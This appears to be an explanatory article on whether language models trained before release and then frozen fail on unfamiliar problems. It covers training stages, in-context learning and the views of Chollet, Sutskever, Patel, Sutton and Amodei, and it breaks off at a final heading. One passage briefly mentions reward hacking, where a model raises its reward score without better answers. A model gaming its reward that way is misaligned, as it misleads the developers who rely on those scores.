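# Why training that ends before deployment may produce good test-takers that fail on unfamiliar problems

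## How a language model is trained and what is fixed when it is released

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights during weeks or months of training and then releases the model. During deployment, when people use the released model, the weights stay fixed until the developer replaces them with a new version. Many researchers argue that systems whose learning stops at release do well on the kinds of problems they were trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones. Others reply that broad enough training teaches general problem-solving, and that a model can learn much of what it lacks from the text it is given.

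### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first. Software cuts a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token the network computes a probability from the tokens before it. Multiplied together, these probabilities give the probability of the whole passage, a decomposition that *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) takes from the chain rule of probability. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, the average of minus the logarithm of each of those probabilities:

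$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $N$ for the number of tokens. The token that came next adds about 0.69 to the sum if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the network gave it a probability of 0.01. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the average. The formula has no term for truth or usefulness. If the network learns any grammar, chemistry or arithmetic at this stage, it does so because that helps it predict text.

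The result is a base model, which makes a poor assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with a question about the capital of Germany. This is a reasonable prediction, since questions in written text often come in lists.

Developers therefore go on to supervised fine-tuning, training the base model on prompts paired with good responses. The loss is still the next-token loss, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes for one family of open models. Only the training text changes, and the model learns to imitate the good responses. Many developers also add preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Some first train a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, and then train the language model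 to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

The stage that matters most for the dispute is reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward. In RL vocabulary the network is a policy, a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next; for a language model, that means from the text so far to the next token. The Chinese company DeepSeek set out one widely known version of the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model produces 16 separate attempts. A program grades them. On a mathematics problem it compares the final answer, which has to appear in a set format, with the known one, and on a programming problem it runs the code against test cases. Each attempt $i$ then gets an advantage, computed from its reward $r_i$ and the rewards of the whole group:

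$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less so, within limits on how much one update can change the model. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the question contributes nothing to the update (counting correctness alone; DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting). So the method depends on the model sometimes producing a correct answer.

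DeepSeek applied this procedure directly to a base model for 10,400 steps. The model's average accuracy on single attempts at the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the competition problems have much the same form as the mathematics in its training, with a question, some working, and a final answer that a program can check.

The need for checkable answers limits what a model can practise in this way. For general requests, where no program can decide whether an answer is good, DeepSeek used reward models, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of a later RL stage. Longer training against them could lead to reward hacking, in which the score rises but the answers don't improve. A checking program is harder to exploit than a reward model, but *What Broke & Why* warns that if the program tests a proxy for the goal, training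 will optimise for the proxy.

The best-documented recent example is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, then up to 100 billion more to prepare the model for long inputs. Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and RL followed. Training the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, took about 47 days up to the finished base model and about 9 days after that. The time spent on each stage is a poor guide to how much it contributes to what the model can do. The stages also overlap, because the second stage's 100 billion tokens already included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare for the later stages.

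Larger projects combine the same training methods in different ways. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek pre-trained the largest model in that series on 33 trillion tokens. It then trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, using supervised fine-tuning and then RL for each. Finally, it trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists do.

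### What the weights hold and what the session holds

When training ends, the developer has a long list of numbers, 1.6 trillion of them in DeepSeek's largest V4 model. These numbers hold everything the model retains from training. It has no separate library of training texts to look things up in.

During use, the model also has a context, which consists of the user's messages, any attached documents, the model's own replies so far, and the results of any tools it has called. The maximum length of the context has grown from 2,048 tokens in OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 to a million in DeepSeek-V4. The context is lost when the session ends unless some software saves it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that most of these networks lack any editable long-term memory.

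A chatbot's weights do not change as people use it, though users can easily think they do when it recalls details from last month. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that such "memory" features keep notes in a separate database, which the model can consult much as it would an attached file, and that praising a model during a chat does not change its weights either. A developer may later collect what users write and train on it. DeepSeek, for example, drew some of the prompts for its reward models from users who had consented. But such training produces a new set of weights, made centrally and released like the previous one.

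A model can still improve within a session through in-context learning, which is improvement from material in its input without any change to its weights. The term became common with GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 by putting worked examples, typically 10 to 100, in the input before the real question. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model answered 64.3% correctly with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several.

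It is unclear whether this counts as learning. The answer to one trivia question seldom contains the answer to another, so the TriviaQA gain presumably came from making the task clearer to a model that already had the facts. Brown and colleagues also had GPT-3 use a novel word after a single definition, and in that case the input did supply new information. They left open whether a model in general learns a new task from its input or recognises one it met in training. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) is more definite that models can learn patterns absent from training, but it also describes the mechanisms as largely unknown. Researchers still dispute how far context can substitute for changing the weights.

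Continual learning is learning that happens during deployment and lasts beyond one session. Some writers use the term more broadly. In *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, Wolfe uses it for the ability to learn from new tasks and data over time, whether or not the model is in use. The obvious way to achieve continual learning is to keep updating the weights. The classic obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which means that training a network on new material tends to damage its earlier abilities, sometimes badly.

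A deployed system can also learn without changing its weights. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe a system in which the model writes a short rule into an external store after each task and can search that store during later tasks. They call this continual learning, and it meets the definition above. A claim that a deployed system learns continually could therefore mean that its weights change or that only its stored rules do.

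### Two meanings of "offline"

Writers on this subject often say that language models learn "offline". The word has an established meaning in RL theory and a newer one in discussions of deployment. RL on language models is offline only in the newer sense.

In RL theory, "offline" describes where the training data come from. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines an offline algorithm as one that learns from a dataset that another policy collected beforehand, without taking any actions of its own. An online algorithm acts, observes the result, adjusts its policy and acts again. An offline algorithm that learns to recommend treatments from old hospital records, for example, has no data on what would have followed from a treatment that nobody gave, and it cannot try one. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies this as the reason offline learning is harder.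 Supervised fine-tuning is offline, since it is close to what RL researchers call behaviour cloning, the imitation of recorded choices.

In the newer usage, "offline" means that learning stops before deployment. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in simulated environments, because in both cases the developer finishes training and then deploys the model as "a static artifact".

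In DeepSeek's procedure, the current model produces 8,192 attempts at a time, which the algorithm uses for 16 updates before the updated model produces a fresh set. This is online learning in the RL theorist's sense, or very nearly, since by the sixteenth update the model has drifted a little from the one that made the attempts. It is offline in Dong and colleagues' sense because all of it happens before release. The theorist's complaint that offline learners cannot test their own guesses does not apply here, because the model tests thousands of them during training. But it tests them on exercises the developer chose, and later interactions with users cannot correct it.

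The argument about good test-takers concerns learning that ends at release. *Position* (2026), which argues for RL systems that keep learning in use, calls this the "train-then-fix paradigm". It contrasts this with continual reinforcement learning, using the definition from *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which counts a problem as continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. Being continual is therefore a property of the problem, and for some problems an agent can stop learning without losing anything.

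### Kinds of unfamiliar problem

A situation is out of distribution when it comes from a different source or mix of conditions than the training did. For a learner driver who has practised only on the streets around the test centre, in daylight and dry weather, another dry afternoon on those streets is in distribution, while an icy mountain road at night is out of distribution. A situation can be hard and still be in distribution, such as a difficult junction that the learner crossed every day in practice.

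Transfer is better performance on one kind of problem as a result of learning another kind. If someone who has practiced driving in town copes with an icy road better than someone who has never driven, the practice has transferred. Establishing this requires comparing the two drivers. Similarly, a language model's score on a new test, whether high or low, does not by itself measure transfer.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of generalisation tests for language systems, lists several ways in which test material can differ from training material, including covariate shift and label shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right response to any given input stays the same, as when a driver meets new roads under the same traffic rules. In a label shift, the right response to the same input changes, as when a British driver in France has to go round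 an ordinary roundabout the other way. The review also has a category of "assumed" shift for studies that do not fit its main types. An outsider who calls a problem out of distribution for a commercial language model is usually guessing at what the model has seen, because developers seldom publish the training text. Olmo 3 is an exception, since Ettinger and colleagues released the training data along with the model.

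Problems also differ in how far they are from those practised in training. The least demanding are new instances of a known type, followed by new combinations of known parts. The most demanding need a concept absent from training. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built matched sets of training and test problems in mathematics around a similar division, which they adapted from Margaret Boden's work on creativity.

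To test new instances, Sun and colleagues train a model to count the rectangles that fit inside a regular octagon, then ask it the same question about a twelve-sided figure. They always make the test instances more complex than the training ones, so a failure can come from the length of the working as well as from unfamiliarity. To test new combinations, they train the model to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, the roots of polynomials, then ask it for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

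Their hardest grade requires a change of strategy. In practice problems, the model counts the words that can be formed from a small stock of letters by going through the cases one by one. The test problem is to count the words of length $n$ that can be formed from three different letters with $n-1$ copies of each. Going through cases doesn't work for a general $n$. The short solution is to count all $3^n$ words of length $n$ over three letters and subtract the three that use one letter $n$ times, which leaves $3^n - 3$.

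This problem comes close to needing a concept absent from training. But counting everything and subtracting the excess is a textbook technique, and Sun and colleagues started from pre-trained models whose training text very probably included it. The practice problems just didn't require it. A clear case would be a network trained on text with every trace of negative numbers removed, which then had to work out 3 − 5. With trillions of tokens of training text, nobody can easily create such a gap or confirm that one exists. A problem's grade also depends on the model, since a concept missing from one model's training may be common in another's.

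## The argument, its three claims and the people who hold or reject it

The case against systems that stop learning at release combines three claims about models, and people who make it often run them together.

1. The coverage claim: models score highly because they trained on problems that resemble the test problems.
2. The transfer claim: what models learn from practised problems carries over poorly to unpractised ones.
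3. The fixed-weights claim: a model that cannot change its weights after release cannot make good what its training left out.

The argument also assumes that people will bring a released model many problems unlike those it practised. If the model's test scores come from training on similar problems, and it transfers poorly to unfamiliar ones, then it will do well on tests and badly on much of what people ask of it. If its fixed weights also prevent it from learning to solve unfamiliar problems after release, it will keep doing badly until the developer trains a new version.

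Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A student who works through ten years of past papers may owe her mark to them and still have learned the subject, which would be coverage with good transfer. A model might transfer little from its training but still pick up a new task from a few pages of instructions in its context, in which case fixed weights would do little harm. Or a model might transfer very well and still be unable to identify which of a firm's clients expects a phone call before an invoice, because that can't be inferred from what other firms do. Someone has to supply that information, and it has to be stored in the weights or elsewhere.

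Continual learning would not by itself fix poor transfer either, because it can be slow and narrow. A system could update its weights every night, need thousands of examples to improve at a task, and then be no better at a similar one. In work that few people record, such as psychotherapy or private negotiation, that many examples may not exist. Solving catastrophic forgetting would go a long way towards answering the fixed-weights claim, but it would not weaken the transfer claim.

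### What a single score can hide

Let $c$ be the share of problems on a test that are familiar to a model from training, $a$ its accuracy on those, and $b$ its accuracy on the unfamiliar rest. Then

$$\text{score} = c\,a + (1-c)\,b$$

Take two invented models and a test on which 95% of the problems are familiar.

| | $a$ | $b$ | Score at $c = 0.95$ | Score at $c = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 86.5% | 55% |
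| Model 2 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 86.5% | 82% |

Model 1 scores 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.865, and model 2 scores 0.95 × 0.87 + 0.05 × 0.77, which is also 0.865. A buyer who sees only these results has no reason to prefer either. If half of the buyer's own problems are unfamiliar, model 2 will solve 82% of the full set and model 1 only 55%.

A score of 86.5% on this test is compatible with any value of $b$. The value of $a$ would have to be 91.1% if $b$ were zero and 85.8% if $b$ were 100%. A second test with a known, different $c$ would separate the models, because the fall in score equals the change in $c$ multiplied by $a - b$. But outsiders seldom know $c$ for a commercial model, and the unfamiliar problems on a test may be harder, which would lower $b$ even in a model that transfers well.

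The coverage claim is true of both models, since both get most of their score from familiar problems. Only model 1 seems to fit the transfer claim. So a critic who shows that a model has practised a test's kind of problem has learned something about $c$ but nothing about $b$. Developers can improve a model's results in use by having it practise more of what people ask for, which raises $c$, or by improving its transfer, which raises $b$. Much of the dispute is about whether enough practice on enough kinds of problem also raises $b$.

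### Chollet on buying skill

The argument predates modern chatbots. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill alone is little evidence of intelligence, since a developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in knowledge beforehand, can make a system as skilled as they like.

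His formula uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Without its weighting terms, and for tasks on which the system reaches a set level of skill, it comes to roughly this:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the task-relevant information built into the system, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much more the test situations require than a solution that is sufficient for the training situations. Suppose two programs with the same priors reach the same chess rating, one after a hundred games and the other after a hundred million. They are equally skilled, but the denominator is much smaller for the program that needed a hundred games.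 If a test contains only situations that the training solution already handles, the numerator is zero, and even a perfect score is no evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense.

Chollet also explains why people read too much into a machine's score. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, which would also help with other tasks. The inference from skill to general ability fails for a machine that acquired its skill in another way. An employer may therefore learn much less about a model from an exam that sorts human candidates well.

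One objection to this argument is that critics of AI have always found a reason to dismiss whatever computers have just learned to do. Chollet quotes a version of this complaint and answers that no single task was ever the mark of intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his definition, accepts efficient skill acquisition as a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. For deployed models, how we define intelligence matters little. Chollet grants that a test score is a good measure for someone who wants only the task as specified, but it is a poor one for someone who needs a system to cope when the task changes.

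Chollet makes the coverage claim in its general form. On transfer, he reported that the AI systems of 2019 could not make sense of situations that deviated slightly from their training, but that was before GPT-3. His definition of intelligence leaves open how well any particular system transfers, and he published the ARC puzzles with the paper to measure this. The definition does not include the fixed-weights claim, so a model with fixed weights that learned new tasks efficiently within a session would seem to qualify as intelligent.

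### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, applied the argument to language models in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). He began with a failure that many users of coding models will recognise. The user points out a bug, and the model agrees and fixes it but introduces a second. When the user points out the second, the model agrees again and brings back the first. Sutskever found this hard to reconcile with the models' good results on difficult tests.

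Sutskever offered two explanations. One was that RL makes models too narrowly focused. The other was that developers take inspiration from the public tests when they choose RL training, because they want good results on release day. Pre-training uses nearly all the text there is, so it requires little choice, but for RL developers must decide which environments (sets of tasks with the software that runs and grades them) to build. Sutskever thought that they draw on the tests inadvertently, and he was relying partly on what he had heard about other companies. He said that this could explain a lot if models also generalise inadequately. He therefore needs both the coverage and transfer claims, because if transfer were good, practice aimed at the tests would prepare a model for other work too.

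He illustrated this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more.

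The comparison is weak evidence for the transfer claim. People expect more of the student who needed only 100 hours because fast progress is a sign of talent. That student had the talent before practising, and the extra 9,900 hours did not destroy any talent in the other student. Patel asked what the quicker student had been doing before the 100 hours, and Sutskever could say only that some people have "it". Patel also suggested that pre-training might already give a model the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice, in which case it is unclear which student a model resembles.

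Sutskever stated the transfer claim outright, saying that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He also argued against attributing the difference to evolution. Evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but mathematics and programming are too recent for it to have done the same there, and people still learn them reliably. He took this as a sign that people have a better method of learning. He said he had opinions about what it is but could not discuss them freely.

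He makes a weaker claim about fixed weights. He would like to release a system that resembles a very able 15-year-old who knows little and then learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. That is a reason to want models to learn during deployment, but it doesn't show that a model with fixed weights could never handle unfamiliar problems.

### Patel on building skills in beforehand

Patel has become one of the best-known advocates of the argument. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that developers now pay a supply chain of companies to build RL environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He argued that if models will soon learn on the job, this "pre-baking" of skills is pointless, and if they won't, AI that can do human work in general is not close. People don't rehearse every piece of software they might one day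 need. He quoted Beren Millidge, who likens the practice to the expert systems of an earlier era, when developers paid specialists to help turn their thinking into code. Developers now pay specialists to write out examples of reasoning for models to imitate.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks because the spending is poor evidence of what developers believe. A developer that expects models to learn on the job in three years can still make money this year from a model that already knows Excel. Patel considers a related reply, that teaching a skill once is cheaper than having every copy of the model relearn it for each customer. He grants this for common tools such as browsers, but says most jobs also require a great deal of skill specific to one company and context.

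His example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said that her recent work had included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel doesn't dispute this, but he argues that the training would cover only one small task, with slides prepared one laboratory's way, and that someone would have to build another training process for the next task. Human workers are valuable because they don't need a separate training process built for each small task. In the formula, $c$ never gets close to 1 for a real job, so a worker's value depends heavily on $b$.

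Patel's June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* added a reason why practice cannot simply expand to fill the gap. He argues that tasks for RL must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that many copies of the model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. Programming meets both conditions, and a developer can give each of a thousand copies of the model an identical copy of the software. Buying something on Amazon is easy to check, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand bots trying the same checkout, so developers have to build imitations of the site. Nobody can build an adequate imitation of an election or a court case, and the real result comes only once, months or years later.

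Patel thinks this helps to explain why computer use has improved much more slowly than coding, though it has still improved quickly. In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei*, the chief executive of Anthropic told Patel that scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had climbed from perhaps 15% to between 65% and 70% in about fifteen months. Patel expects rapid progress once models can write faithful imitations of websites on their own. Elections and court cases support his argument better, but even there he has shown only that a model cannot practise them at scale. Whether a model has to practise an election campaign before it can give good advice on one depends on how well skills learned elsewhere transfer, and he calls that an open empirical question.

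### Sutton and others on learning that stops

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has as his first objection that the model's weights are fixed after training. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview from 2026, he finds it weird that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from a system that no longer learns. Javed, his former student and co-founder at the company Oak Lab, says developers can do as much pre-training as they want, provided the model keeps learning afterwards.

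They argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. Whatever an agent knows is therefore a rough approximation, and it does best if it keeps adjusting that approximation to the part of the world it is in. They reject synthetic training data on the same grounds. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Human experts would have to work out the right training data before anyone could generate it, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that engineers had kept correcting the simulator against the real world. He would have the car learn from that feedback directly.

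Silver and Sutton (2025) made a broader case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience, and listed four ways these agents would differ from present ones. They would have continuing streams of experience rather than short exchanges. They would act in and observe an environment through more than dialogue, receive rewards based on what happens there rather than on people's prior judgement, and plan or reason in terms that need not be human. Only the continuing stream bears directly on the fixed-weights claim. A developer could adopt the other three and still freeze the weights at release, and RL that rewards a model when its code runs correctly is already a step towards rewards based on the environment.

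Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) reach a similar position from cognitive science in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. They write that deployed models learn "essentially nothing" and that the learning is in effect outsourced to the human experts who rebuild them. They argue that more training data will not fix the mismatch between training and use, because real data are heavy-tailed and the world keeps changing. Heavy-tailed data include so many kinds of rare case that new ones keep turning up however much data a developer has collected, and changes in the world would make even a complete collection out of date.

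These are good reasons to expect unseen cases, which is the premise about the world, but they don't show that a model will fail on those cases. That depends on transfer, and Dupoux and colleagues credit learning from observation, the family of methods that includes pre-training, with supporting "robust transfer" to later tasks. Their argument is strongest when the world changes. If a government alters a tax rule after a model's release, transfer won't reveal the new rule. But the model can read the rule if someone puts it in the context, so anyone who makes the fixed-weights claim also has to show that context is not enough.

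Javed at least addresses this. He told Sequoia Capital that context changes a model's state but that the weights must be able to change too. His example is people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are and can't walk, then learn to walk again over two or three years by looking at their feet. This suggests that some learning is too deep for notes and instructions, but it doesn't show how much ordinary work requires such learning.

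### The laboratories' reply

The opposing view comes mainly from people who train the largest models. The main figures on both sides have a commercial interest in the debate. Amodei sells the current kind of model, while Sutskever, Sutton and Javed run companies that are looking for alternatives.

Both sides claim support from *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton's short 2019 essay. According to The Decoder, it argues that the biggest advances have come from machines that learn with massive computation and little built-in knowledge. Amodei told Patel that this was basically his own earlier hypothesis, that computation, plentiful and broad data, and a scalable objective matter, while clever new methods matter very little. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models are an example both for and against his lesson, because they made enormous scaling possible but depend on a limited supply of human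 text.

Amodei argues against the transfer claim from the history of pre-training. The first GPT model trained on a narrow body of text, mostly fiction as he remembers it, and getting better at predicting that text did little to improve its predictions of other kinds. GPT-2, which trained on a broad collection of web pages, did generalise. He recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact thing before. He thinks RL is now broadening in the same way, from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He told Patel that developers build environments to get that kind of generalisation, not to cover every skill, just as they did not try to cover every possible sentence in pre-training.

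This also explains the spending that puzzled Patel, since a developer would want many different environments if variety produces general ability. But it is still an argument from analogy, and pre-training text covered nearly everything people write about, while RL environments cover only what someone has found a way to grade and repeat. Amodei says models already generalise substantially from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, but he gave no measurements in the interview. He also named uncheckable tasks, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, as his one fundamental uncertainty.

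Critics also complain that models need far more data than people do. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes the laboratories' answer that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so what matters is how well the model learns within a session. Amodei accepts that the difference from human learning is a puzzle but guesses that it doesn't matter. He argues that a brain starts with structure that evolution gave it, whereas a network starts from random weights, so training has to do some of evolution's work as well as some of a lifetime's. Sutskever's remark about mathematics and programming weakens this comparison but doesn't refute it, since evolution may have given people general abilities that happen to be useful for both.

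Spreading the cost of training across customers makes good sense for skills that many of them share. It makes much less sense for knowledge of one laboratory's slides, because a single customer would have to bear the cost. AI laboratories rely on context for that kind of knowledge. Amodei told Patel that a million tokens can hold what a person would need days or weeks to read, and he described learning within a context as something like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". His evidence comes from programming. Users of Anthropic's coding tool rarely complain that the model hasn't spent a year at the company, because reading the codebase into its context gives it what a new employee would take months to absorb.

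Patel objected that a codebase is an external memory that few other jobs have. He gave the example of his video editors, who come to understand his tastes and his audience's over several months. He said that models do "a seven-out-of-ten job" of picking clips from a transcript, and that he has no ongoing way to help them improve. Amodei replied that a sufficiently capable system would learn the job by looking through past interviews, the history of edits and viewers' reactions, and by asking Patel and his staff questions. He guessed that this was one to three years away. If he is right, a system that searches well enough could find much of what looks like unwritten knowledge. The two disagree partly about how much of a job has been recorded.

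Amodei himself reckons that six months of work would not fit into a million tokens. He regards longer contexts as an engineering problem, and he suggested that if models get worse on very long inputs, the cause may be that they trained on shorter ones. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks how practice on office tasks will prepare a model to build a business from scratch if practice on short inputs does not prepare it for long ones. He says he may be reading too much into Amodei's remark, and he probably is, because trouble with long inputs could come from how the network handles position and memory and have little to do with carrying skills from one task to another. His other objection is harder to answer. Whatever a model learns in a session is lost if it never gets back into the weights, and he estimates that a laboratory uses 30% to 50% of its computing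 power to serve users. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who is given more and more classroom case studies but has never been allowed to take an internship.

Some people at the laboratories say instead that models will soon learn continually. Transformer reports that Amodei called the problem "not as difficult as it seems" in August 2025, and that Sholto Douglas, a prominent researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution during 2026. Amodei told Patel that a solution had a good chance of arriving within a year or two, and that most of the economic value would come without it. The fixed-weights claim is false if context is enough, but if a solution is on its way, the claim may be true of today's models and soon stop mattering.

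Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues that scaling alone will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. Transformer also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who makes the weaker claim that models could have a transformational impact even if they stayed at roughly their current level and lacked continual learning. Someone who accepts all three claims can agree with Mowshowitz, because a system that fails on unfamiliar problems can still change an economy in which enough of the work is familiar.

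## What theory says about a system that stops changing its weights

Both sides of this dispute rely heavily on comparisons with students, interns and new employees. Theorists have also proved results about learners that train first and act afterwards. These results are more precise than the comparisons, but their assumptions only partly fit a language model, and several of them are not about fixed weights.

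### Copying an expert

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good responses. A known weakness of imitation is that the learner trains on the situations an expert got into. When the learner is in use, its own actions affect what it faces next, so one mistake can lead to a situation the expert never faced. A language model that writes a false line in a proof has to continue from that line, and the proofs it learned from may contain few examples of how to do so.

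Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can compound, with a bound on the damage that grows as the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. The expert follows a policy $\pi^*$ and the learner a policy $\pi$. Every step costs between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps. The learner's error rate $\epsilon$ is how often it disagrees with the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert meets. Then

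$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The learner has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, so the probability that it makes one is at most $T\epsilon$. After that, training guarantees nothing about its behavior, and it may incur the full cost on each of the at most $T$ remaining steps. The expected extra cost is therefore at most $T^2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, this bound is 10, a tenth of the worst possible total. At 1,000 steps it equals the worst possible total, so it is no longer informative.

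Real tasks can come close to this. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item. In use, it has to predict from its own previous prediction. At an error rate of 0.001, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 items, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not spread. Pre-training and supervised fine-tuning have the same form as this example, since the network always sees the real preceding text during training.

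The remedy is to train the learner on situations it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, lets the current policy act, asks the expert what it would have done in each situation that came up, adds the answers to the training data, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats. For a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations that it meets itself, they prove

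$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If $u$ is 1, the extra cost in the example is at most 0.1. If the expert would need five steps to repair a mistake, each at full cost, it is 0.5. When nothing can repair the mistake, $u$ can be as large as 100 and the bound returns to 10. So the hundredfold improvement is the best case, for tasks more like drifting out of a lane than driving off a cliff. It also assumes that the learner can get its error rate as low in its own muddled situations as in the expert's tidy ones, which may be a lot harder.

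This work doesn't show that deployed systems must keep learning, though people sometimes cite it for that claim. DAgger makes all its corrections before release and produces a policy with fixed weights. The quadratic bound is an argument against learning only from records of what others did, which RL theorists call "offline" learning. The kind of RL DeepSeek uses already trains the model in situations its own actions produce, although the model gets a grade at the end rather than expert advice at each step, as in DAgger.

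The bound adds to the coverage claim. Even on a familiar problem, a model's own earlier mistakes can lead it into situations it didn't practise, and a longer task gives more chances for this to happen.

Even for pure imitation, the square is not inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitation with the logarithmic loss, the one that language models use. Ross and colleagues had taken the error rate as given, whereas Foster and colleagues asked how far the learner falls short of the expert after $n$ demonstrations of a task with $H$ steps. Under favourable conditions they found

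$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \lesssim \frac{H\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

Here $J$ is total reward, so higher is better, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. A task ten times as long then needs ten times as many demonstrations for the same shortfall. Under a quadratic law, it would need a hundred times as many. If the total reward has a ceiling that does not depend on the task's length, the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on length either. Without further assumptions, a learner that can consult the expert does no better.

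They also trained imitators of a simulated walking robot and of an agent playing an Atari game, varying the length of the task. The shortfall did not grow with length. It was also largely independent of length in a simplified test of language generation, though those results were less clear-cut.

The favourable conditions are that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner applies one rule at every step, and the learner can represent the expert's rule exactly. Human writing fails the first condition, because two mathematicians will continue the same proof differently. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can return when rewards accrue at every step, unless mistakes are recoverable, which roughly means that $u$ is small. The third condition is also doubtful, because writers draw on diagrams, conversations and memories that never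 reach the page. Foster and colleagues think that consulting an expert probably does help in practice, and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why. Theory therefore gives no firm reason to expect quadratic growth in a language model's errors, or to rule it out.

### Not knowing which environment this is

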